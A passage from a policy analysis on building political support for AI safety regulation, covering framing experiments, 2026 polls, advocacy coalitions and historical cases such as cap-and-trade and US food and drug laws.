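Critics often say that describing the danger as extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Nature*'s editors made this argument in 2023, and the essay *Big bang, low bar*, which disagrees with them, quotes them as calling such narratives "fearmongering". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and might distract policymakers, but it did not rule out catastrophe.

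Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how different descriptions of AI affect public opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

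In the first study, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. The second study instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. The third study asked all three questions.

The headlines about catastrophe raised belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Belief that AI could cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the second increase wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction,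 and in the third study the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and not statistically significant.

Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read, and they expected the two to be about equally serious if they happened. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a sympathetic response, argues that worries about AI generally add to one another. It also objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" and argues that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result.

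The experiments test a narrower question than the one critics raise. People can easily worry about two things at once, but legislative committees have limited hearing days and editors have limited space, so distraction could happen there even if no reader's opinions changed. The participants also came from Prolific, a paid online panel, and saw only a handful of headlines. Advocates may find the size of the effects more sobering, since a page of alarming news moved people by only about a quarter of a point. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance and willingness to sign a petition, but their published article focuses on beliefs about risk, and people whose beliefs grow stronger won't necessarily sign a petition.

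### Agreement is wide, and not very deep

Polls on the pace of AI have been consistent in 2026, considering how much their questions vary. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The other results come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026), Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressive groups.

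| Pollster, 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Speed at which the *use* of AI is moving in the US | 6 in 10 too quickly, 3 in 10 right pace, 6% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center, February | Speed at which AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Speed of AI advancement | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
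| AP-NORC, reported by Labow, September | Speed at which AI is developing in the US | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Navigator Research, October | Whether AI needs more or less regulation | 66% more, 12% less |

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 per cent chose it. AP-NORC, whose answers left almost no room for the undecided, found more people content with the current pace of AI development than Pew did, but about as many who thought it too fast. In Navigator's poll, 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation, as did 57 per cent of people who said they loved AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

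Questions like these don't ask respondents to give anything up. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a typical one, how far people agreed or disagreed "that AI requires regulation", without saying what the rules might be or who would pay for them. Opinion can change quickly when a question names a price. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37 per cent would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if it added $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12 per cent if it added $50. Support for regulation might also fall if people expected to pay for it. Fox News did ask voters about one trade-off in late 2025, between careful development and rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, though the word "careful" may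 have made that option more appealing.

People's priorities are a better guide to how strongly they feel. Navigator asked Americans which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share naming AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. That puts AI level with crime and taxes, but still far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and healthcare (41 per cent). Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but only about a fifth name AI among their five priorities, and fewer still are likely to base their vote on it.

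People who want AI regulated don't necessarily want a new agency to do it. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts outside government and industry, a third of respondents chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, and 21 per cent chose the AI companies. In Fox's January poll, 63 per cent doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Labow reports that 39 per cent trust neither party on the subject, while 23 per cent trust the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans, so neither party has much of a lead yet.

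The polls don't show clearly how much the public worries about extinction. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, but nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Navigator's most common top concern, at 44 per cent, combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and "AI threatening humanity" in a single option, so we can't tell how many people were thinking of scams rather than extinction.

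### When a warning backfires

The Environmental Protection Agency has long outlasted a vivid warning that did not come true, though some critics say the public will stop listening if a predicted disaster does not come. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famine on that scale never came, and opponents of environmental regulation have been quoting him ever since. The agency opened two years after the book appeared, and its supporters could point to smog and polluted rivers, so their case did not depend on Ehrlich.

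So far, the public shows little sign of tiring of warnings about AI. Well over three years after the statement on extinction, Navigator found support for more regulation six points higher than in December 2025, though the technology's progress and the incidents of 2026 may explain the rise better than any message does. No widely known forecast of extinction has yet passed its date and failed, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show how people would react years later. Advocates who attach a year to their warning take a greater risk than those who describe what could happen if companies reach a certain capability without safeguards.

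Activists may become discouraged before the public does. Benford found that the more disarmament campaigners stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, the less they believed they could do anything about it. They kept going by telling one another that they had a duty to act.

Another worry is that warnings encourage governments to race. A government told that a technology is powerful enough to end civilisation may conclude that it had better build it first. People who make this argument sometimes cite the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. But the physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted most of it, wanted the United States to speed up its own research, so Roosevelt's response was roughly what he had asked for, whereas AI safety advocates are asking for restraint.

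Showing that warnings of extinction had backfired would require evidence of officials citing them as a reason to develop AI faster. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, a view he could hold without believing that AI threatens extinction. They also report that leaders of companies building frontier models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The public doesn't seem very enthusiastic about the race, since slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China was highly important. Describing the danger as a matter of national security carries a more obvious risk, because advocates who use the Chinese threat to win controls on chip exports also strengthen the best-known argument against restricting American companies.

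## Who joins the coalition

Each description of the danger attracts different allies, such as parents' groups or trade unions. Advocates need them because no organisation in the AI safety community has enough members or influence on its own to persuade a legislature to create a regulator. But allies have their own demands, some of which have little to do with a regulator.

### What allies bring, and what they ask for

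Unions, churches and local associations have members in many legislators' districts, so they can promise or withhold votes. Research groups supply expert witnesses and people who can draft a bill. Foundations and rich donors pay the staff. An unexpected ally, such as a conservative family group in a campaign full of computer scientists, makes it harder for opponents to dismiss the cause as partisan or eccentric.

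Allies also matter after a law passes. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) describes how professional environmental groups kept pressing the Environmental Protection Agency with reports, lawsuits and lobbying after the laws of the early 1970s took effect. When conservatives tried to roll back the rules under Reagan, the groups recruited hundreds of thousands more supporters by post.

In return, a new member may want an extra clause, a say over tactics or a different priority. Funders can ask for a great deal. Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that in the early twentieth century donors used their money to shift the NAACP's focus from lynching and mob violence to education, which Francis calls "movement capture". The education work eventually led to the Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation, so the shift may not have been a bad choice, but donors had more say in it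 than members did.

### Varied goals and varied tactics

*Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* (Olzak and Ryo, 2007) tested whether a more varied movement does better. It used records of 292 national Black membership organisations active between 1955 and 1988, covering 23 kinds of goal and 51 kinds of activity. It measured variety with the Simpson index, which is the chance that two groups picked at random differ. For goals, the index is 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of groups with goal i. If half the groups worked on voting and half on schools, it would be 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5.

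More varied goals went with more protest the next year. Olzak and Ryo estimate that a rise of 0.001 in the index went with about 7 per cent more protests. More varied tactics had no clear effect on protest, but both more varied tactics and a larger number of organisations went with a larger budget for the US Commission on Civil Rights, a body that investigates and reports. Olzak and Ryo suggest that people deciding whether to march respond to a group's goals, while officials respond to its tactics.

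As the movement grew, its tactics became more varied until there were 108 organisations, and its goals until there were 127. Beyond those points variety fell, which the study attributes to competition for the same supporters and money. Higher charitable giving by foundations and companies went with more varied goals, while higher NAACP and church membership went with more varied tactics. If AI safety followed the same pattern, a community that depends on foundations would have too little variety in tactics, which is the kind officials respond to.

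These findings come from about thirty yearly observations, and the index for tactics stayed between roughly 0.94 and 0.97. The study also left out research centres and other organisations run only by staff, which make up much of the AI safety community. The Commission on Civil Rights has no enforcement power, so a bigger budget for it is a modest success by this report's test.

### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

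Researchers call the influence of a movement's radical groups on its moderate ones the "radical flank effect". It is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

To see how radical groups affect moderate ones, the sociologist Herbert Haines studied the financial accounts of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. As radical groups emerged, the moderates' income from white donors, foundations, churches and other outsiders grew, while the two most radical groups lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had benefited the moderates. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46 per cent of the income figures were estimated or missing,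 and that the seven did not include the Black Panthers and Black Muslims, who were central to the argument. Donations also rose across the whole movement in the 1960s, so the moderates' income might have grown anyway.

Experiments can better separate cause from coincidence. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, asked 2,772 people in two online studies to read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics but kept the second, a moderate group, the same. In the animal rights version, the first group's radical members blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails on meat lorries, and in some cases advocated violence.

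Support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 when another group used radical tactics, and from 69.3 to 73.2 in a climate version that used a different scale. Each rise is about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small relative to the variation in people's answers. In the animal rights study, radical tactics cut support for the radical group itself from 3.94 to 2.99, and radical aims cut it from 4.46 to 2.53. Radical aims did not significantly change support for the moderates.

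The researchers admit that reading about the two groups one after the other encourages people to contrast them. Outside the laboratory, opponents try to blur the difference. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports similar experiments with 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. In the first, a radical group raised support for the moderates, but in the second it only lowered support for the radicals.

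Willer and Feinberg also ran six earlier experiments, reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. A radical group might therefore make its moderate allies more popular but their cause, which is what legislatures vote on, less popular.

### How the climate coalition lost

In 2009 and 2010, American environmental groups tried to pass a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total carbon emissions, issues permits that firms can trade, and lowers the limit over time. They had money, experts and a sympathetic president. They worked mainly through the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), an alliance of large companies and a few national environmental groups formed in 2007. *The Too Polite Revolution*, by Bartosiewicz and Miley, reports that USCAP had 32 members by the end of 2008.

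Members of the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of companies and environmental groups, paid $100,000 a year, and their chief executives negotiated details such as how many emissions permits each industry would get. The environmentalists expected business support to bring Republican votes. In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against.

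Skocpol argues that the bargain favored the companies. A company could negotiate good terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups' whole strategy depended on a deal, so they kept making concessions on free permits and offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions elsewhere. They also couldn't campaign for a tougher bill without breaking the agreement.

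Other organisations were supposed to win over the public, mostly through advertising. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had about $80–100 million a year. Its advertisements called for action in general terms and rarely explained what a law would do for a household. In a May 2009 poll, 24 per cent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

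Skocpol contrasts this with Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition that supported President Obama's health reform over the same months.

| | USCAP (climate) | HCAN (health) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Large companies, national environmental groups | Unions, consumer and community groups |
| Price of a leading place | $100,000 a year and the chief executive's time | Agreed principles, two staff, about $500,000 in cash and other resources |
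| Base in the districts | None of its own | Local partners in dozens of states from 2008 |
| Outcome | Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 | Law passed in March 2010 |

Health Care for America Now (HCAN) raised $47 million, much less than the climate campaigns spent. In January 2010 a Republican won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and both the health bill and the climate bill were in trouble. HCAN dropped its favourite provision, a government-run insurance plan, but its local partners kept pressing House Democrats until the health bill passed. No comparable network existed to press senators on the climate bill.

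Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP, disputes this in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He says USCAP was only one part of a plan that also included public campaigning, and that USCAP was the main reason the bill passed the House. He thinks the plan was sound but poorly executed, while Obama put health care first and oil companies spent heavily against the bill. He also says many environmental groups with strong local networks sat out the fight because the bill didn't excite them. This somewhat supports Skocpol's case, since the concessions to business were part of the reason for their lack of enthusiasm. David Roberts, in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, blames supporters for relaxing after the House vote while conservative protesters filled town hall meetings.

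The economist Ashwin Rode and a co-author point instead to lobbying. They calculated that it cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. The firms that expected to lose from the bill spent less than the expected winners but used their money more effectively. Even a 42 per cent chance would mean the bill came close to passing, which Skocpol denies. In *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, she reports that more than two dozen Democratic senators had already voted to rule out passing climate legislation by a simple majority, so the bill needed 60 votes.

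The comparison with health reform is also imperfect, because Democrats had wanted health reform for decades but were divided by region over the climate bill. The Washington insiders Skocpol interviewed also thought HCAN had made little difference. A better-organised climate coalition might still have lost, but the environmentalists in USCAP had no organised supporters in the states to call on when senators wavered.

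### The AI safety coalition in late 2026

Groups that want tougher rules for AI have formed several overlapping alliances. The table lists examples of each kind.

| Kind of group | Examples | What it can add | What it tends to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research non-profits | FAR.AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Technical evidence | Safety testing, or a halt |
| AI advocacy groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI | Lobbyists, draft laws | Binding standards |
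| Protest groups | PauseAI, Stop AI | Volunteers, press attention | A pause or a ban |
| Child safety | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us | Parents, young people | Limits on chatbots |
| Consumer and civic | Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause | Known names, members in many states | Safe products, less corporate influence |
| Labour | Teamsters, Writers Guild | Votes in the districts, strikes | Protection for jobs and pay |
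| Religious and conservative | Institute for Family Studies | Access to Republicans, churchgoers | Protection for families |

In 2025 conservatives helped defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. The populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn opposed it, and 99 senators voted to remove it. That October, Bannon and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Such allies agree on stopping something, which is easier than agreeing on the powers of a new agency.

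A letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026 is a good test of how far the coalition can agree on a positive programme. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published it, and 20 organisations and five individuals signed. They made three demands:

1. The government, and not the companies, should set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent evaluators should examine advanced models, and companies should have no choice about it.
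3. Federal law should set a minimum and leave the states free to go further.

About eight of the organisations work mainly on AI, but groups that do not, such as Common Cause and Consumer Reports, also signed a text that refers to "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". This is fairly good evidence that concern about severe risks has spread beyond the AI safety community. To join, the child-safety groups accepted minimum demands that left out further rules on children's chatbots, which the letter mentions only as deserving attention. They may have thought this worthwhile because the third demand protects the state laws they have worked for.

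The demands amount to much less than a lasting regulatory institution. The signatories did not name a body to set the standards, and they did not ask for staff, money or the power to fine companies. Congress could satisfy much of the first demand by giving the task to a small existing office.

Signing a letter also commits an organisation to much less than lending HCAN two members of staff. No union, church body or protest group signed, though the organisers may not have asked them. Skocpol told climate campaigners to recruit unions and churches, among other groups, before their next attempt, because environmentalism had remained a cause of the educated upper middle class. AI safety is also largely a cause of that class.

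Few foundations fund the AI safety community, and for most of its history the largest has been Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up as Open Philanthropy. Concentrated money can pay for long-term work that members' fees would never cover, but it can also commit a whole field to one strategy. Before the climate fight, several foundations commissioned a joint plan that made a cap on carbon a priority, and then committed more than $1.1 billion over five years. Few other funders were backing an alternative in case the plan was wrong.

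### Whose harms count

Scholars of AI ethics, who study harms such as biased medical software and face-recognition errors, look like natural allies because they also want outsiders to scrutinise AI companies, but none of their main research groups signed the September letter.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) presents the ethics side's complaint that AI safety researchers have defined catastrophe in a way that leaves out racism, despite its catastrophic effects on Black people. Silva argues that whoever defines a catastrophe decides whose suffering counts. Most frontier developers' safety policies have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. Silva doesn't think this omission is accidental, drawing on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace many of the AI safety movement's ideas to eugenics.

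On the safety side, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that machines smarter than people are a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. People who hold this view can also argue that extinction would kill the disadvantaged along with everyone else, and that the danger could be real whatever the history of the idea.

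Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from how Silva classified the papers. Each paper went into a single class, with ethics defined as research on harms to people and groups, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, so a paper on racial harm would usually count as ethics. The sorting also relied on titles and abstracts, where technical authors often say little about society. Still, only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race at all, which is hard to explain by classification alone.

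AI safety advocates and ethics scholars can work together without agreeing on which dangers matter most. Mandatory independent evaluation could cover discrimination as well as dangerous abilities. Safety advocates would have to accept a longer and more contentious list of tests, and ethics scholars would have to campaign alongside people whose motives many of them distrust.

### The argument over a mass movement

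Some advocates think the coalition needs far more people. Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest, argued in *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025) that movements need grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political openings. It suggested linking harms people already see, such as wrongful arrests, to insiders' warnings about extinction.

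Supporters of this approach also point out that quiet influence has produced fragile gains. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts that President Biden's 2023 order on AI included disclosure rules, and that Trump rescinded it. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, cites the campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with public support. That campaign took twenty years to end the trade and about three more decades to end slavery, which is much too slow for anyone who expects superhuman AI soon.

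Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues against building a popular movement for AI safety in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He argues that the right policies change with the technology, while a movement's supporters hold on to the demand that first attracted them. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would be useless now. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths, but no such figure exists for the risk of extinction. Anger about jobs or big technology companies could therefore take over the movement. Opponents could also call public concern manufactured if they found that AI safety donors had paid to organise it. According to Leicht, officials in the Trump administration already watch how these donors spend their money.

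The Townsend Plan's trouble with its $200 pension supports Leicht's first point. His fear that protesters will discredit experts has weaker support, because in the experiments radical tactics mostly helped moderates. Leicht accepts that radicals can help when the public sees them as clearly separate from moderates, but he argues that shared donors make such separation unlikely in AI safety. PauseAI has radical aims but forbids its members to break the law, and in Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's study, radical aims combined with moderate tactics did little for moderates. The risk of discrediting experts could grow as others adopt more radical tactics. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist linked to Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

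Leicht would prefer separate groups that speak for particular constituencies, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work against AI-generated images of child abuse. The September coalition looks much like this. But narrow groups, like child-safety campaigns, tend to win narrow laws that don't address the most capable models.

### The precedent of genetically modified crops

Advocates of AI protest favour the precedent of Europe's campaign against genetically modified crops, in which protesters beat a rich industry without a disaster or very large crowds. Between 1996 and 1999, public opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had frightened people about food and biology, although neither had much to do with the crops. Environmental, consumer and religious groups campaigned alongside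 farmers. Supermarkets removed the products, several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and from 1999 the Union approved no new ones for several years.

The main study applying this history to AI came out of a summer research project. Its only researcher disclosed having taken part in AI protests. The work on crops involved 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, which is reasonable for a short project but far less than a scholarly history would need. The review of research on protest, which is the source of the advice to AI groups, took about ten more hours. The researcher also saw an advantage in AI companies spending less on lobbying than biotechnology firms once had, but that judgement is out of date because companies have since backed political funds of over $100 million.

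A companion survey of six other cases, including nuclear weapons and geoengineering, deserves much less weight because its estimates of protest's effect are one person's guesses after two to four hours of research on each case. One estimate is that protests made Europe's crop moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. The survey also left out cases where governments restrained a technology without significant protest, so it can't show how often that happens.

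The crop campaigners won a halt to approvals rather than a new regulator. They also had Green ministers in several governments, and a few countries together could hold up a decision for the whole European Union. American states might play a similar part by passing strict laws that companies would rather replace with one national rule. The researcher doubted this, because a company can move its headquarters to a friendlier state. Moving would help less against a law that covers every company selling its models in the state, and the September signatories' third demand would keep such laws in force.

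## How a crisis becomes a law

Europe's campaigners against genetically modified crops won without a disaster involving the crops themselves. American laws on food and medicines have usually passed only after a disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Many agencies did begin that way, but someone had often drafted the bill years before the scandal, and many scandals have led to no law.

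### Windows, events and fading interest

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed 247 people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to learn why some ideas reach a vote and others don't. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Specialists refine their proposals for years whether or not anyone powerful is interested, while elections and the public mood change for other reasons. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period when attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide and a law can pass. Legislators can rarely write a good regulatory statute in a few weeks, so they use an existing draft. Kingdon's theory explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because it is hard to tell that a window was open until a bill has passed.

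Like an election, a focusing event can open a window for legislation. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his model, officials pay more attention when the press covers a disaster heavily, when it causes more damage and deaths, and when it affects a wider area.

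Public attention then fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the rise and fall of attention to a problem in five stages. At first only experts worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it. In the third stage they gradually realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth their interest declines. In the last stage the problem gets less attention than it did at the peak but more than it had at the start.

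Downs relied on his impression of one issue, the environment. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. The changes came in bursts, at the peak of public concern or just after it. Two-thirds of the changes to environmental bodies and more than half of those to energy bodies came after 1970.

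In policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before. Government also tended to replace organisations rather than close them. The federal government grew over most of this period, which would raise the later figures anyway, and the count gives a minor reorganisation the same weight as the founding of a regulator. Even so, the evidence supports Downs's view that a burst of alarm can have lasting effects.

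### Disasters that changed little

Birkland's research shows that whether a disaster leads to new policy depends heavily on the kind of disaster, though it doesn't yield a percentage that do. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, he lists events that each triggered a change in policy, including the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California. He left out hurricanes because he could find only one, Andrew in 1992, with as much influence on state policy, even though hurricanes do enormous damage and strike the United States in most years. Part of Birkland's explanation is that seismologists and engineers had long campaigned for earthquake research and stricter building codes, while hurricanes had no comparable group of experts with a list of demands.

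Having a proposal ready isn't always enough. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later the Senate voted on a bill, sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican, to extend background checks on gun buyers. The bill got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

In 2017 hackers took the personal data of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Congress made it free to freeze credit files but passed no general law on data security. Most victims never noticed any harm, and those who did could rarely trace it to the theft. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress responded by creating a White House office to coordinate preparations for the next pandemic, but gave it no power over any laboratory or company.

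A serious cyberattack by AI agents could easily resemble the Equifax theft, leaving a very large number of people each slightly worse off. AI safety advocates have experts, as the earthquake engineers did, but no agreed list of demands yet.

### 1906: a finished bill and a novel about meat

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can be sold in the United States, got its powers in three main rounds. Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law* dates the first broad food bill in Congress to 1879. That year a grocery wholesaler, urged by a relative who edited a trade paper, offered prize money for a model law. An English food analyst won by adapting a British act of 1875. A committee of the National Board of Trade, a business body, revised the draft, and a Connecticut congressman introduced it in 1881.

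The more reputable food companies wanted a law because cheap adulterated goods were undercutting them. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture from 1883, brought farm chemists, state officials, women's clubs, doctors and journalists into the campaign. Between 1898 and 1900 he held three national congresses to settle disputes such as the one between butter and margarine makers, but they only partly succeeded. The House passed a bill twice, but whiskey blenders and patent medicine makers kept it from becoming law.

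Then in 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a socialist novel with a few pages on filthy conditions in Chicago's meat plants. Meat sales fell by half. President Theodore Roosevelt had asked for a food law in December 1905 and the Senate had already responded, but the House leadership seemed likely to ignore the bill again. Roosevelt called in the Speaker and insisted on a vote. He signed the Food and Drugs Act on 30 June.

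The scandal was about meat, which Congress dealt with in a separate inspection bill. It mainly helped the food and drug bill reach the floor after 27 years of drafts. Law and Libecap (2004), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, similarly conclude from the legislative history and statistical tests that sensational journalism decided the timing, while companies, reformers and officials had long been fighting over the content. There was little evidence at the time that processed food was poisoning people on a large scale, and they argue that journalists and ambitious officials gained from saying it was. Skeptics could make the same complaint about critics of AI companies.

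The new law let officials seize mislabelled goods and prosecute the sellers. Food and drug companies then worked to weaken the standards that the Department of Agriculture proposed, according to American Heritage's *Doctor Wiley and His Poison Squad*. The Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels didn't cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress extended the ban to those claims in 1912, but only when they were fraudulent as well as false.

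### 1938: what a hundred deaths added

Cavers, one of three outside advisers who helped draft the next law, describes its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. In early 1933 Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, convinced Rexford Tugwell, an official close to President Franklin Roosevelt, that the old act was beyond repair. FDA officials, government lawyers and the three advisers wrote a replacement between late March and June. Senator Royal Copeland, a doctor, introduced it on 12 June and later admitted that he hadn't read all of it.

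The drafters had met drug and food companies but had not shown them a draft. Cavers came to think this was a mistake, because it aroused suspicion that never quite went away. Industry lawyers soon got weaker bills of their own introduced in Congress, so a crisis might have led Congress to pass one of those instead. Consumers' Research, the most militant consumer group, called Copeland's compromises a betrayal, and many liberals who might have helped gave up on the bill. Women's organisations were disappointed too, but they worked harder for the bill.

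The public heard almost nothing about the bill, since newspapers and magazines depended on advertisements for the products it would affect. Cavers counted one front-page story about it in the *New York Times* in five years, which reported a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it mounted an exhibition of harmful and fraudulent products, which a journalist named the "Chamber of Horrors".

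In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the new drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. Its pharmacist had checked the taste, smell and appearance. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, puts the deaths at 107, many of them children. Only about six of the 240 gallons had reached patients before FDA staff recovered nearly all the rest. They had legal grounds to act only because the company had called the product an "elixir", a word that implied alcohol. The company paid a $26,000 fine.

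Cavers concedes that none of the bills since 1933 would necessarily have prevented this, because none required a company to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. Copeland and a House colleague, Virgil Chapman, then drafted such a requirement. The 1933 drafters had avoided licensing, and Cavers thought their bill's troubles proved that anything more ambitious would have been politically impossible. Yet on 5 May 1938 the Senate passed Copeland's version of the safety requirement without debate.

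The deaths did much less to strengthen the rest of the bill. The FDA had wanted control over advertising for food, drugs and cosmetics, but in March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress left that power with the Federal Trade Commission. The industry preferred the commission's milder penalties. In June apple growers, who feared limits on pesticide residues, got the House to let any federal district court block an FDA regulation, and House and Senate negotiators had to soften the clause.

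Accounts differ on whether the poisonings also caused the law to pass. Junod doubts that it would have passed without public support, and credits the horror of the deaths with pushing it through. Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that supporters were mainly fighting to stop Congress from gutting it. Both can be right if the deaths determined when the law passed and how strong its drug provisions were.

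### 1962: a near miss that a senator's staff made public

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. A former company executive then said that some of the products didn't work, according to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The 1938 law required drugs to be safe but in most cases did not require them to be effective. Kefauver's 1961 bill covered drug testing as well as prices. Industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of his own party opposed it, and the White House did not support it.

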